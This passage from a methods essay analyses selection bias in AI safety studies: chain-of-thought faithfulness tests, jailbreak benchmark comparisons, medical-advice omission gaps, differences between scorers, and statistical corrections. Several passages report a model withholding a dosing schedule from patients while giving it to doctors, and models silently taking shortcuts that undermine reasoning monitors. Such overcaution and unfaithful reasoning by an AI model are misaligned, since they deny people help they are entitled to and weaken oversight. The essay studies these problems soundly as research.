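Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured this kind of selection in research on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Developers monitor this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, which works only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produces the answer. Researchers often test faithfulness by changing one step and checking whether the final answer changes as it should. Some do this only for questions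 that the model originally answered correctly. In a review of 18 papers, Pan and Pan found analyses with this restriction and others that selected cases differently, for instance by keeping only questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning.

Let C be 1 if the model answers the original question correctly and 0 if not. Let A, which no longer stands for a safety practice, be 1 if the model gives the right new answer after the change and 0 if not. Because both variables are 0 or 1, the share of correctly answered questions that pass the test is E[AC]/E[C]. The share of all questions that pass is E[A]. The covariance of A and C is E[AC] − E[A]E[C], and E[C] is the share of questions that the model answered correctly, P(C=1). Dividing the covariance by this share leaves exactly the gap between the two pass rates:

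$$\Delta=\frac{\text{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}.$$

This is algebra and requires no causal assumptions. The gap is zero if correctness and passing the test are uncorrelated. It is also zero if the model answers everything correctly, because restricting to correct answers then removes nothing.

Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems in which each step depends on earlier ones, so a program could calculate the correct answer before and after any change. These results are from the model GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems.

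| | Passed the test | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 299 | 216 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 |

The pass rate is 50.7% among all problems (507 of 1,000) but 58.1% among those answered correctly (299 of 515). The gap is 7.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 10.4. Three other models that made mistakes also had positive gaps, of 6.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, though the intervals for the two smallest gaps include zero.

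Unequal gaps can distort a comparison between models. GLM-5.3's pass rate was higher than the older GLM-5.2's by 6.7 points on all problems and by 12.5 points on correctly answered ones. GLM-5.2 attempted only 100 problems, so both differences are imprecise.

One possible reason for the gap is difficulty. If hard problems make a model both answer wrongly and fail the test, then keeping only the correct answers selects easy problems. Pan and Pan measured difficulty by D, the number of operations in a problem that they could change, and divided the covariance into two parts:

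$$\text{Cov}(A,C)=\text{Cov}\big(E[A\mid D],E[C\mid D]\big)+E\big[\text{Cov}(A,C\mid D)\big].$$

The first part, which comes from differences between problems with different numbers of operations, accounts for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, or 3.1 of the 7.4 points. The second part comes from problems with the same number of operations, and nobody has explained it. The 42.8% isn't a causal estimate. When Pan and Pan grouped the problems by how much the change altered the right answer, the share fell to 26.6%. The number of operations is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Accuracy fell from 75% on problems with one operation to 30% on those with eleven, but the pass rate fell from 92% to between 32% and 43% in the middle of the range and then rose to 55%.

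Another possible reason is collider bias. A model can reach a correct answer through its written reasoning or through a shortcut, such as copying a hint, so the diagram contains *use of reasoning → correct answer ← shortcut*. Keeping only correct answers opens this path. In theory, the resulting bias can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. In Pan and Pan's hypothetical example, one model passes on 45% of all problems and another on 70%, but among correctly answered problems the first passes on 50% and the second on 31%.

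Pan and Pan detected no shortcut use in the main runs, although the problems contained hints. Their detector would have missed a model that silently copied a correct hint, and about 72% of the hints were correct, so they cannot rule shortcuts out. But their simplest model of shortcuts predicted gaps 6 to 12 times larger than those observed. In separate small experiments, they told models to rely on a stated value that was wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in all 12 cases and GLM-5.2 in none of 5. So a model can take shortcuts when told to, and scoring only correct answers would hide the cases in which the shortcut failed. The 7.4-point gap is good evidence of selection, but its cause could be difficulty, shortcuts or something else.

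Pan and Pan recommend scoring every problem whenever possible, which removes the selection whatever its cause. The meaning of the score is still somewhat uncertain, because a model that got the original problem wrong may pass the test by coincidence. Scoring every problem is also hard outside mathematics and logic. If a researcher changes one step in a model's reasoning about a medical case, usually no program can calculate what the new answer should be.

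## Published comparisons of model safety, tested against the trial they imitate

Several of the errors described so far come from choices researchers make when they design a study, such as which models to include and when to start counting harm. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, offer a way to catch these errors early. The researcher first writes a protocol for the randomised experiment that would answer the question, called the target trial, and then imitates each part of it as closely as the data allow.

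The protocol has seven parts: who is eligible, which interventions the trial compares, how it assigns them, when follow-up starts and ends, what the outcome is, which effect the trial estimates, and how the researchers will analyse the data. Hernán and Robins give the example of a trial to test whether hormone therapy after menopause causes breast cancer. Researchers would enrol women within five years of menopause who had never had cancer and had not taken hormones in the past two years. They would randomly assign the women to start the therapy or go without it, and count cancers over the next five years.

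Study design also reversed the apparent effect of hormone therapy on coronary heart disease. An early observational study compared women who were already taking hormones with women who weren't, and found less heart disease among the users. A later randomised trial found that starting the therapy raised the risk. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe how other researchers then reanalysed the early study's data. When they compared women who had just started the therapy with women who hadn't, they found an increase much like the one in the trial. The harm occurs soon after starting the therapy, so many susceptible users had already fallen ill before the first study began, and the remaining users were unusually robust.

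The same kind of correction removed an apparent benefit of statins, which lower cholesterol. One study had found that the odds of lung cancer among long-term users were about a quarter of those among other people. When other researchers compared people who started statins with people who didn't, the hazard ratio for cancer was 1.02. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) reports that 70% of a representative sample of 200 drug studies had at least one bias caused by their design.

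Cashin, Hansford and colleagues wrote a reporting standard for the method, called TARGET, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, which the medical journal JAMA published in September 2025. Under its 21 items, researchers should describe each part of the target trial next to how they imitated it, and state the assumptions behind their causal claim.

Writing a protocol doesn't make the groups comparable, though. Vart (2026) objects in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* that even the word "emulation" overstates what the method can do, because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment. Hansford, Islam and colleagues warn against using TARGET to grade a study's risk of bias. But the list helps identify which experiment a study would have to resemble for its conclusion to follow.

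### Why both groups need the same start time

Hernán and Robins call the start of follow-up "time zero". A case has to meet the eligibility criteria and begin one of the interventions at that moment, and only later outcomes count. This prevents the simplest form of reverse causation. In the earlier example of 200 models, past incidents were ten times as common among guarded models because developers had added safeguards in response to those incidents. A researcher who follows the protocol would start counting incidents on the day developers add the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard halves the chance of an incident over the following year.

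| Models at time zero | Number | Chance of a new incident | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier incident, guarded | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Earlier incident, unguarded | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| No earlier incident, guarded | 16 | 2.5% | 0.4 |
| No earlier incident, unguarded | 144 | 5% | 7.2 |

New incidents occur in 13.9% of the guarded models and 7.3% of the unguarded ones. The ratio has fallen from ten to 1.9, because the old incidents no longer count as outcomes. What remains is confounding by indication, since developers still chose which models to guard by looking at their history. The protocol deals with this under assignment. Comparing only models with the same history gives the correct ratio of one half. (Incidents that began before time zero and came to light afterwards would still cause trouble, as they did with the undiagnosed lymphomas.)

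Researchers also need to choose when to start counting incidents for unguarded models. In another invented example, developers release 1,000 equally dangerous models on the same day. In each half-year, 10% of the models still in use have a serious incident, and their developers withdraw them. After six months, developers add a useless safeguard to half of the 900 that remain. Over the whole year, 45 of the 450 guarded models have an incident (10%), compared with 145 of the 550 that never got the safeguard (26%). The safeguard appears to prevent more than half of incidents because only models that got through the first six months without an incident could receive it. Epidemiologists call those months immortal time. If the researcher starts counting at six months for both groups, the rates are equal.

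A model that never gets a safeguard has no natural start date. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* suggests pairing each case that starts treatment with an eligible case that hasn't yet started, and giving both the same start date. If a developer adds a monitor to a model in March 2026, that model would be compared with a similar one in use without a monitor that month.

In a study of a training practice, time zero comes before release. Hernán and Robins don't allow eligibility criteria that depend on anything after time zero, so the study breaks this rule if it includes only released models. A study of filters that developers add to models already in public use doesn't have this problem.

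### Do the three safest models show that reasoning helps?

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families on five sets of prompts, using 4.6 million requests. The three models with the lowest attack success rates were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. All three are reasoning models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues conclude that this result "substantiates the significant advantage" of built-in reasoning for safety.

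The conclusion is causal, so it implies a trial. The table compares one version of that trial with the study.

| Part of the protocol | Trial that would support the claim | What Li and colleagues had |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Base models, before anyone decides whether to release the finished versions | Recent, popular models that developers had already released |
| Interventions | Training to reason before answering, or to answer directly, with the same safety training | Reasoning and other models with different safety training |
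| Assignment | Random | Each developer's choice |
| Start of follow-up | The start of post-training | After release |
| Outcome | Harmful final answers, with the same scoring for both groups | Harmful answers or harmful reasoning, according to one language model |
| Estimand | Average difference in attack success rate across the base models | None stated for the comparison of the top three |
| Analysis | All the models in one group against all those in the other | The three safest models in a ranking |

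The analysis is the weakest part. Of the 32 models, 18 are reasoning models, so three models drawn at random would all be reasoning models about 16% of the time. The two GPT-OSS models are also close relatives. If they count as one, the relevant figure is the chance of drawing two reasoning models, which is 31%. Li and colleagues also name three families as the most vulnerable, and two of them, Seed-OSS and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, consist of reasoning models, so the inference drawn from the top three would also imply that reasoning is dangerous.

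Assignment is a problem because reasoning varies with the developer, release date and architecture. The three safest models also share a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Li and colleagues decline to credit the architecture because the models' safety training isn't comparable, a good reason that applies equally to reasoning. None of the reasoning models is older than January 2025, while 11 of the 14 other models come from families that appeared by March 2025. Release date can therefore confound this comparison, as it did with capability. Newer models can be safer without any reasoning. Ministral-3-14B-Instruct, from December 2025, had an attack success rate 40.2% lower than that of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, from 2023.

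The eligibility criteria could add collider bias by selecting popular models. One possible path is *reasoning → popularity ← readiness to comply → attack success rate*. Reasoning may make a model popular by making it more capable. A model that doesn't reason might need to be popular for another reason, such as rarely refusing requests, which would also make it easier to attack. Compliant models would then be overrepresented among the non-reasoning models in the sample, making reasoning look safer than it is. But nobody has measured whether compliance makes these models popular, or by how much.

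### Comparing a model with itself or a close relative

Li and colleagues also have better evidence, much of which contradicts their main finding. Ten of the models can answer with or without reasoning first, so each can be compared with itself, keeping the developer, release date and architecture the same. For four of them, the study reports detailed attack success rates on SorryBench, one of the five prompt sets, measured without the additional attacks the researchers built.

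| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning, counting only the final answer | Reasoning, counting harmful reasoning too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

The study counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is harmful, and by this measure reasoning raises the average rate of unsafe responses by 7 points. A model that answers directly has no reasoning to count. If only final answers count, the difference shrinks to 1.5 points, so about four-fifths of the apparent harm comes from how the study defines an unsafe response. Li and colleagues also noticed that the language model judging the responses sometimes flags reasoning that only discusses a harmful request before the tested model refuses it. Counting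 harmful reasoning makes more sense if users can read it than if the developer hides it.

Reasoning made most of the ten models safer against the strongest attacks. On one set of prompts, the attack success rate of GPT-OSS-120B was 0% with reasoning and 35.2% without it. This comparison is imperfect because Li and colleagues had to suppress the GPT-OSS models' reasoning through the prompt format, and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes still reasoned in its answer.

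Turning reasoning off tests the effect of using reasoning in a model that already has the ability. The claim about built-in reasoning also covers the effect of training a model to reason, and comparing three pairs of models tests that more directly. In each pair, the developer made a reasoning version and a direct-answer version from the same base. In Alibaba's two pairs, the reasoning versions were more vulnerable under ordinary conditions but less vulnerable to the strongest attacks. In Mistral's pair, the reasoning version was consistently less safe.

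DeepSeek distilled DeepSeek-R1 into five smaller models by training them on its reasoning, and Li and colleagues compared each with an earlier model from the same family. Under a milder kind of attack, 7.9% of attacks on one set of prompts succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 58.6% succeeded against the distilled Llama model. The judge is unlikely to account for a difference this large. However, DeepSeek made the distilled model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a later version. DeepSeek's training may well have removed safe behaviour, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of the newer starting model.

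The five comparisons are even weaker evidence about reasoning in general. All five distilled models had the same teacher and developer, so they test only one training recipe. The comparisons lacked a third version that DeepSeek had trained on ordinary answers, so the loss of safety could come from the reasoning data or simply from further training without enough safety examples. Some of the comparison models were base models that had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse. Under the milder attacks, two of the distilled models were safer than their comparison models. Li and colleagues call the loss of safety systematic, which is too strong for five models with mixed results.

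Li and colleagues therefore demonstrate a measurement problem, and their paired results show that the ranking does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Their evidence supports only the much narrower conclusion that reasoning often protected these models against the strongest attacks and often made them somewhat less safe otherwise.

### A prediction about safety training, tested on five models

Gringras (2026) registered a prediction before collecting the main data for *IatroBench*, a study of harmful omissions in medical advice, and so avoided one weakness of the top-three argument. Gringras wrote 22 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair describe nearly the same case, but one is a question from a patient and the other is a consultation from a doctor. In one pair, someone is about to run out of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the doctor a schedule for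 reducing the dose but refused to give one to the patient.

Each response received an omission score from 0 to 4, where 4 is the most harmful. A model's gap is its average score on the patient versions minus its average on the doctor versions, so a positive gap means it left out more for patients. Gringras predicted that the gap would grow with the amount of safety training, and used public information to rank six models by this amount. The registered plan excluded GPT-5.2 from the test because the model often returned nothing. The results for the other five follow.

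| Model | Rank by safety training | Gap | Rank by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | +0.38 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | +0.37 | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | +0.18 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | +0.31 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | +0.65 | 5 |

The rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times18}{5\times24}=0.10,$$

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Five models can come in 120 different orders, and 57 of these give a correlation of at least 0.10, so the p-value is 57/120, or 0.475. The data don't support the prediction.

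They don't refute it either. Gringras notes that with five models the correlation would have to be above 0.90 to be significant. Counting the possible orders gives almost the same threshold. Five of the 120 orders give a correlation of 0.90 or more, so exactly 0.90 would just pass, with a p-value of 0.042. To reach that, the gaps would have had to follow the predicted order with at most one swap between neighbours. Gringras also tested whether the correlation was close to zero and could not establish that it was. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.79 to 0.85, so it includes both strong negative and strong positive correlations.

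How many models would be enough? To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with the same kind of one-sided test, a researcher needs about 25 independent models. For a correlation of 0.3, the number is about 70. Few safety studies have that many, and related models provide less information than their number suggests. If n models come from families of m models each, and results within a family have a correlation of r, then for a practice that each family either uses throughout or not at all, the effective number of models is roughly

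$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

Li and colleagues' 32 models come from families averaging about 2.5 members. If the correlation within families were 0.7, the 32 models would provide about as much information as 16 independent models.

With so few models, a single exclusion can change the result. GPT-5.2 returned no text for 73 of the 220 doctor prompts in the main run, and for none of the patient prompts. Scoring the empty responses as the worst possible omissions gives GPT-5.2 a gap of −0.52, and leaving them out gives +0.41. Including GPT-5.2 in the test would have made the correlation −0.09 with the first gap and 0.49 with the second. Neither correlation is significant with six models. The second is also open to selection bias, because it excludes responses based on something that happened after the model saw the prompt.

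The choice of judge matters even more. The table uses scores from Claude Opus 4.6, which also scored its own responses. A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, found a gap of +0.06 for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the most safety training, and +0.83 for Llama 4, the model with the least, reversing their order. The average gap under this judge was only +0.22, and most of it came from Llama 4. If Llama 4 had the largest gap of the five models, the correlation could not have been above zero, whatever the order of the other four.

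The two judges mostly scored different responses to these prompts, so part of the change could be due to chance. But they also disagreed about identical texts. Gemini gave a score of zero to 477 of the 551 responses in which Claude found a harmful omission. Much of this disagreement comes from Gemini's scoring rules, under which a response is nearly harmless if it offers the user at least one practical way forward, such as going to an emergency department. Two doctors who used the same rules agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, or better.

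A target trial for Gringras's prediction would take several base models and randomly assign each an amount of safety training. The study instead compares finished products from five developers, using one person's ranking of how much safety training each received. "More safety training" could mean more examples, different examples or a different method, so the intervention is unclear. Capability is also a likely confounder. Llama 4 left out a great deal in both the patient and doctor versions, averaging 2.53 and 2.15 respectively, which suggests that it often lacked the knowledge to help anyone. How much such differences distorted the correlation cannot be determined from the scores, so confounding by developer remains a possibility, while the dependence on the judge has been demonstrated.

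Gringras's finding about the prompts is better supported, because the researcher controlled which version each model received and gave every model both. All five models had a positive gap when Claude scored them, and the average under Gemini had a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.36. The averages from two other judges, which scored smaller samples, were also positive, but their intervals included zero. The versions differ in wording and clinical detail as well as in who is asking. The results therefore support only the claim that these models tended to give fuller answers to the doctor versions of these prompts, and whether safety training is the reason remains unknown.

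### How much depends on the scorer

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, directly measured how scoring affects benchmark results. They paired each of five benchmarks' prompt sets with each benchmark's scorer, and tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations. A scorer includes the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for calling a response unsafe. Each model answered each prompt only once and all five scorers graded that same response, so any difference between scorers on the same prompts must come from the scoring.

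The scorers disagreed widely. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer labelled 97% of responses unsafe, while the other four labelled about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same responses that way. Across the study, a model's unsafe rate varied more when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed the same (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points) than when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed the same (9.9 points).

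Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive". Changing the scorer mattered more than changing the prompt for only 8 of the 13 models, with a p-value of 0.05. The models are also far from independent, since four are standard models, three are variants with the tendency to refuse removed, and six are fine-tuned versions made by other people. The results demonstrate that scorers disagree on these models, but it is only plausible that scorers generally matter more than prompts.

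A strict scorer does not distort a comparison if it is equally strict with every model, but a scorer can distort one if it reacts to a style of response that the safety practice encourages. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scorers often disagreed about responses that refuse a request but still explain the topic. In an invented example, a model without a practice gives 30 harmful answers to 100 prompts and refuses the rest in a single sentence. With the practice, it gives 15 harmful answers, 35 short refusals and 50 refusals with an explanation. If the scorer flags only harmful details, the practice cuts the measured unsafe rate from 30% to 15%. If the scorer also flags half of the explanations, the practice raises the measured rate from 30% to 40%. Li and colleagues had the same difficulty with reasoning, which gave their judge more text to flag.

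Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of their comparison of rankings because it labelled nearly everything unsafe. Gemma-2-9B-IT stayed among the three safest models in every remaining combination, and two of the variants without refusals stayed among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more, and one that its maker had fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine positions. Agreement between benchmarks also varied by subject, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 for fraud and deception but only 0.29 for privacy, perhaps because people find it easier to agree on what counts as help with fraud.

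If Li and colleagues' models behave similarly, the GPT-OSS models would probably stay near the top of the ranking with a different judge. Two models in the middle could easily swap places, and studies comparing safety practices usually depend on many middle-ranked models.

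## Weighting, bounds and sensitivity analysis

Even a carefully designed study of released models can be biased by how developers chose what to release. In the invented example of 400 models, a safety practice would cut the share of harmful models from 6.0% to 4.8% if developers released all of them. Yet among the models they did release, the share is 4.16% with the practice and 3.14% without it. Statisticians have several methods for correcting such a comparison, or at least for bounding its error. The methods differ mainly in what a researcher has to know about the unreleased models.

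### Weighting by the chance of release

Inverse probability weighting counts each observed case more heavily the less likely it was to be observed. If developers release one in ten models of a certain kind, each released model of that kind counts as ten. Let A stand for the practice, U for latent hazard, R = 1 for release and Y = 1 for serious harm. Then model i gets the weight w, and the estimated harm rate in each group is a weighted average:

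$$w_i=\frac{1}{P(R{=}1\mid A_i,U_i)},\qquad \text{estimated harm rate}=\frac{\sum_i w_iY_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose for the moment that somebody could measure latent hazard and knew all the release rates.

| Released models | Number | Chance of release | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted harmful models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the practice, low hazard | 90 | 90% | 1.11 | 100 | 1.6 |
| With the practice, high hazard | 60 | 60% | 1.67 | 100 | 8 |
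| Without it, low hazard | 60 | 60% | 1.67 | 100 | 2 |
| Without it, high hazard | 10 | 10% | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The weighted harm rate is 9.6 in 200 with the practice and 12 in 200 without it. These are the correct 4.8% and 6.0%.

The weights must depend on hazard. Developers released 75% of the models with the practice and 35% of the others. Weights of 1/0.75 and 1/0.35, based only on these rates, would count every model within a group equally, so the harm rates would stay at 4.16% and 3.14%.

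Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, set out the conditions for this kind of correction in drug discovery, where safety models learn only from the compounds that chemists chose to test. The researcher has to measure enough of what influenced selection that, among cases alike in those respects, selection no longer depends on the outcome. Every kind of case also needs some chance of selection, and the researcher has to know the selection probabilities or estimate them well. Nobody can estimate a 10% release rate without counting the 90 models developers kept back, and *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* notes that data on unselected cases are often unavailable. For those 90 models, the researcher needs to know the hazard and whether they had the practice, but not the harm they would have done.

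Weighting by an imperfect measure of hazard removes only part of the bias. If a benchmark correctly labels 80% of high-hazard models and 80% of low-hazard ones, weighting by the release rate for each label gives harm rates of 4.4% with the practice and 3.8% without it, so the practice still looks harmful. *Non-random sampling leads to biased estimates of transcriptome association* reports a similar result from a simulation of genetic studies. Weighting reduced the average bias from 73.6% to 24.4% when the researchers knew the sampling probabilities, but only to 44.5% when they had to estimate them. As with confounding by indication, the best variable to use is the test score that the developer acted on, even if it measures hazard badly.

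Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, derive a limit on the error that remains when the weights leave something out. They study language models that meet different texts in use than in testing, where the omitted variable might be who wrote a text. Their limit is

$$|\text{error}|\le |\rho|\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

The researcher can calculate σ, the spread in the outcome that the measured variables leave unexplained, and ν, the root-mean-square size of the weights, but must guess the other quantities. C_Y describes how much the omitted variable would improve the prediction of the outcome, C_D describes how much it would change the weights, and ρ is the correlation between those two contributions.

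If the weights ignore hazard, the limit for the released models without the practice is 2.9 percentage points, exactly the gap between 3.1% and 6.0%. Hazard accounts for only 2.6% of the variance in harm among these models, but when harm is rare, a variable that explains almost none of the variance can still halve the estimated rate.

Weighting works much better when the developer controls the selection. Frauen and colleagues point out that often only some of a language model's outputs get a label. Suppose an automatic filter flags 10,000 of a million conversations, and staff read half of the flagged ones and 1% of the rest. They find harm in 20% of the flagged conversations they read and 0.1% of the others. Of all the conversations they read, 6.8% are harmful, but weighting the flagged ones by 2 and the others by 100 lowers the estimate for the full million to 0.3%. That estimate is trustworthy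 because the developer set the reading rates rather than estimating them.

### Rare releases and impossible ones

In the release example, ten models represent a hundred, so each harmful model among the ten adds five percentage points to the estimated harm rate without the practice. On average, one of the ten will be harmful, but there is a 35% chance that none will be. In that case, the estimate drops to about 1% and the practice appears to multiply harm almost fivefold. If two are harmful, the estimate is about 11%.

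Real weights can be far more extreme. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* estimated what share of patients tested for respiratory viruses would have tested positive on BNP, a blood test for heart strain that doctors ordered for only some of them. In 626 cases the estimated chance of getting the BNP test was below 1%, and only three of those patients got it. Weighting raised the estimated share of positive results from 9.28% to 10.87%. Capping the most extreme weights lowered it to 8.54%, below the unweighted estimate.

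Capping the weights is a common remedy. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* finds that capping makes estimates steadier but biases them, because it gives less weight to the rare cases that carry the most information. If the largest allowed weight in the release example were 5 instead of 10, the estimated harm rate without the practice would be 4.7%, and the practice would seem to make no difference.

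If developers never release a high-hazard model without the practice, the weight for such models is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Every model released without the practice would be low-hazard, with a harm rate of 2%, so the data would contain no information about high-hazard models without it. Dunn and Beltran likewise note that reweighting cannot recover results for compounds that a safety rule always kept out of testing. The researcher needs either outside evidence, such as tests of the shelved models, or a narrower question. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers guidance on choosing an estimand that the data can support. Here it would be the effect on low-hazard models, where the practice lowers the harm rate from 2% to 1.6%. This estimate is correct, but it leaves out the models people are most worried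 about.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed another method in the 1970s for data on wages, which exist only for people who have jobs. Its attraction here is that nobody has to measure latent hazard. The model has one equation for release and one for harm:

$$R=1\ \text{ if }\ \gamma_0+\gamma_1A+\gamma_2Z+v>0,$$

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1A+u,\quad\text{known only if } R=1.$$

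Y is now a model's harm rate in percentage points, and β₁ is the effect of the practice. The terms v and u contain all unmeasured causes of release and harm, respectively. Latent hazard makes release less likely and harm more likely, so it gives v and u a negative covariance, κ. Z is a variable that affects release but not harm.

If u and v are jointly normal and v has a variance of 1, the average harm rate among released models is

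$$E[Y\mid A,Z,R{=}1]=\beta_0+\beta_1A+\kappa\,\lambda(\gamma_0+\gamma_1A+\gamma_2Z),\qquad \lambda(c)=\frac{\varphi(c)}{\Phi(c)},$$

where φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. The correction λ grows as release becomes less likely. It is 0.42 at a release rate of 75% and 1.06 at 35%.

Without Z, this doesn't help, because the observed difference of 1.02 points would equal β₁ − 0.63κ, one equation with two unknowns. The data fit equally well if κ is zero and the practice raises harm by 1.02 points, or if κ is −3.5 and it lowers harm by 1.2 points.

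The supply of chips for serving users could be Z, because a developer short of chips might shelve a model regardless of how safe it is. Suppose that when chips become plentiful, developers release 70% of their models without the practice, up from 35%, and the harm rate among these released models rises from 3.1% to 5.1%. The higher harm rate shows that developers had been holding back the more hazardous models. It implies a κ of about −3.5, which gives the correct effect of −1.2 points.

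But a chip shortage probably affects harm in other ways. Developers use many of the same chips for safety training and testing, so a model they finish during a shortage might be less safe. Fewer people would be able to use it, which would also change how much harm it does. The shortage would also need a cause unrelated to the developer's model. If it arose because the developer had built an unusually large model, Z would partly measure that model's capability. Even with a perfect Z, the estimates would still rely on normal distributions. The invented hazard isn't normally distributed because it has only two levels. With κ at −3.5, the statistical model gets the difference between the two harm rates right but puts the rates at 5.6% and 6.8%, both about 0.8 percentage points too high.

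### Worst-case bounds

Another economist, Charles Manski, is known for asking what the data imply with no assumptions about the missing cases. The harm rate is lowest if none of the unreleased models would have caused harm and highest if all of them would have. For each group of models,

$$P(Y{=}1\mid R{=}1)\,P(R{=}1)\ \le\ \text{harm rate if all were deployed}\ \le\ P(Y{=}1\mid R{=}1)\,P(R{=}1)+P(R{=}0).$$

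To calculate the limits, the researcher needs only the harm rate among released models and the share of models that developers released. For models with the practice, the lower limit is 4.16% of 75%, or 3.1%, and the upper limit is 25 points higher. The table also shows the results under slightly stronger assumptions.

| Assumption about unreleased models | With the practice | Without it | Effect of the practice |
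|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1–28.1% | 1.1–66.1% | −63 to +27 points |
| At most 10% would cause harm | 3.1–5.6% | 1.1–7.6% | −4.5 to +4.5 points |
| The same, and they are at least as dangerous as released models | 4.2–5.6% | 3.1–7.6% | −3.4 to +2.5 points |

Both added assumptions are true in the example, but the researcher still can't tell whether the practice helps. The bounds in the first row would be of little use even if developers released 99% of the models in each group. The missing 1% in each group would leave them two percentage points wide, and the true effect is only 1.2 points. Worst-case bounds are much more useful for common outcomes with large effects than for rare, serious harm.

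### Bounding the bias from a hidden cause

Smith and VanderWeele (2019), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, get tighter limits by asking how strong the hidden cause is. If the researcher wants the effect on the released models, the limit depends on two ratios. RR_UY is the largest factor by which the hidden cause changes the risk of harm among released models. RR_AU is the largest factor by which any level of the hidden cause is more common among released models with the practice than among those without it. Then

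$$\frac{\text{observed risk ratio}}{\text{true risk ratio}}\le\frac{RR_{UY}\times RR_{AU}}{RR_{UY}+RR_{AU}-1}.$$

In the example, high hazard raises the chance of harm fivefold. High-hazard models make up 40% of the released models with the practice and 14.3% of those without it, a ratio of 2.8. The limit on the distortion is therefore 5 × 2.8/6.8, or 2.06. The actual distortion is 1.65, since the observed ratio is 1.32 and the true ratio is 0.80. Dividing 1.32 by 2.06 gives 0.64, so a researcher who knew the ratios of 5 and 2.8 could conclude that the practice reduces harm among released models by at most 36%, but couldn't rule out that it increases harm.

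Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum (2025) prove in *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias* that this limit is as tight as possible when the outcome is rare enough, as it is here. A different hidden cause with the same two ratios could produce the full distortion of 2.06. They also warn that the method assumes the hidden cause accounts for all the non-causal association among the selected cases, which is harder to judge than the usual assumption of no confounding. Smith and VanderWeele wrongly thought this condition held in one example.

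The four-ratio bound from the obesity debate is Smith and VanderWeele's version for the whole population. It is much looser for the invented models, where it implies only that the true ratio is at least 0.23. Zetterstrom and colleagues tighten it by using the release rates. The harm rate among released models is then treated as known, and only the rate among unreleased models is uncertain. With release rates of 75% and 35%, the lower bound rises to 0.54. Any developer would have these two rates on file, and using them closes more than half of the gap between 0.23 and the true ratio of 0.80.

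### E-values and their critics

A researcher who can't put a number on either ratio can ask how large both would have to be to explain the whole result. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, the answer is

$$RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced this number as the E-value, for unmeasured confounding. Smith and VanderWeele show that the same formula applies to selection bias when the selected cases are the ones of interest. In their example, a study of patients with advanced coronary artery disease, the risk of death was 1.50 times as high among patients whose BMI was ten units lower. A hidden cause would need ratios of 2.37 to explain this, or 1.74 to make the confidence interval include no effect.

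The E-value for the released models is 1.98. Both real ratios are larger, so hazard could easily explain why the practice looks harmful. But the researcher wouldn't know the real ratios, and the E-value contains no information about them because it is calculated only from the observed risk ratio.

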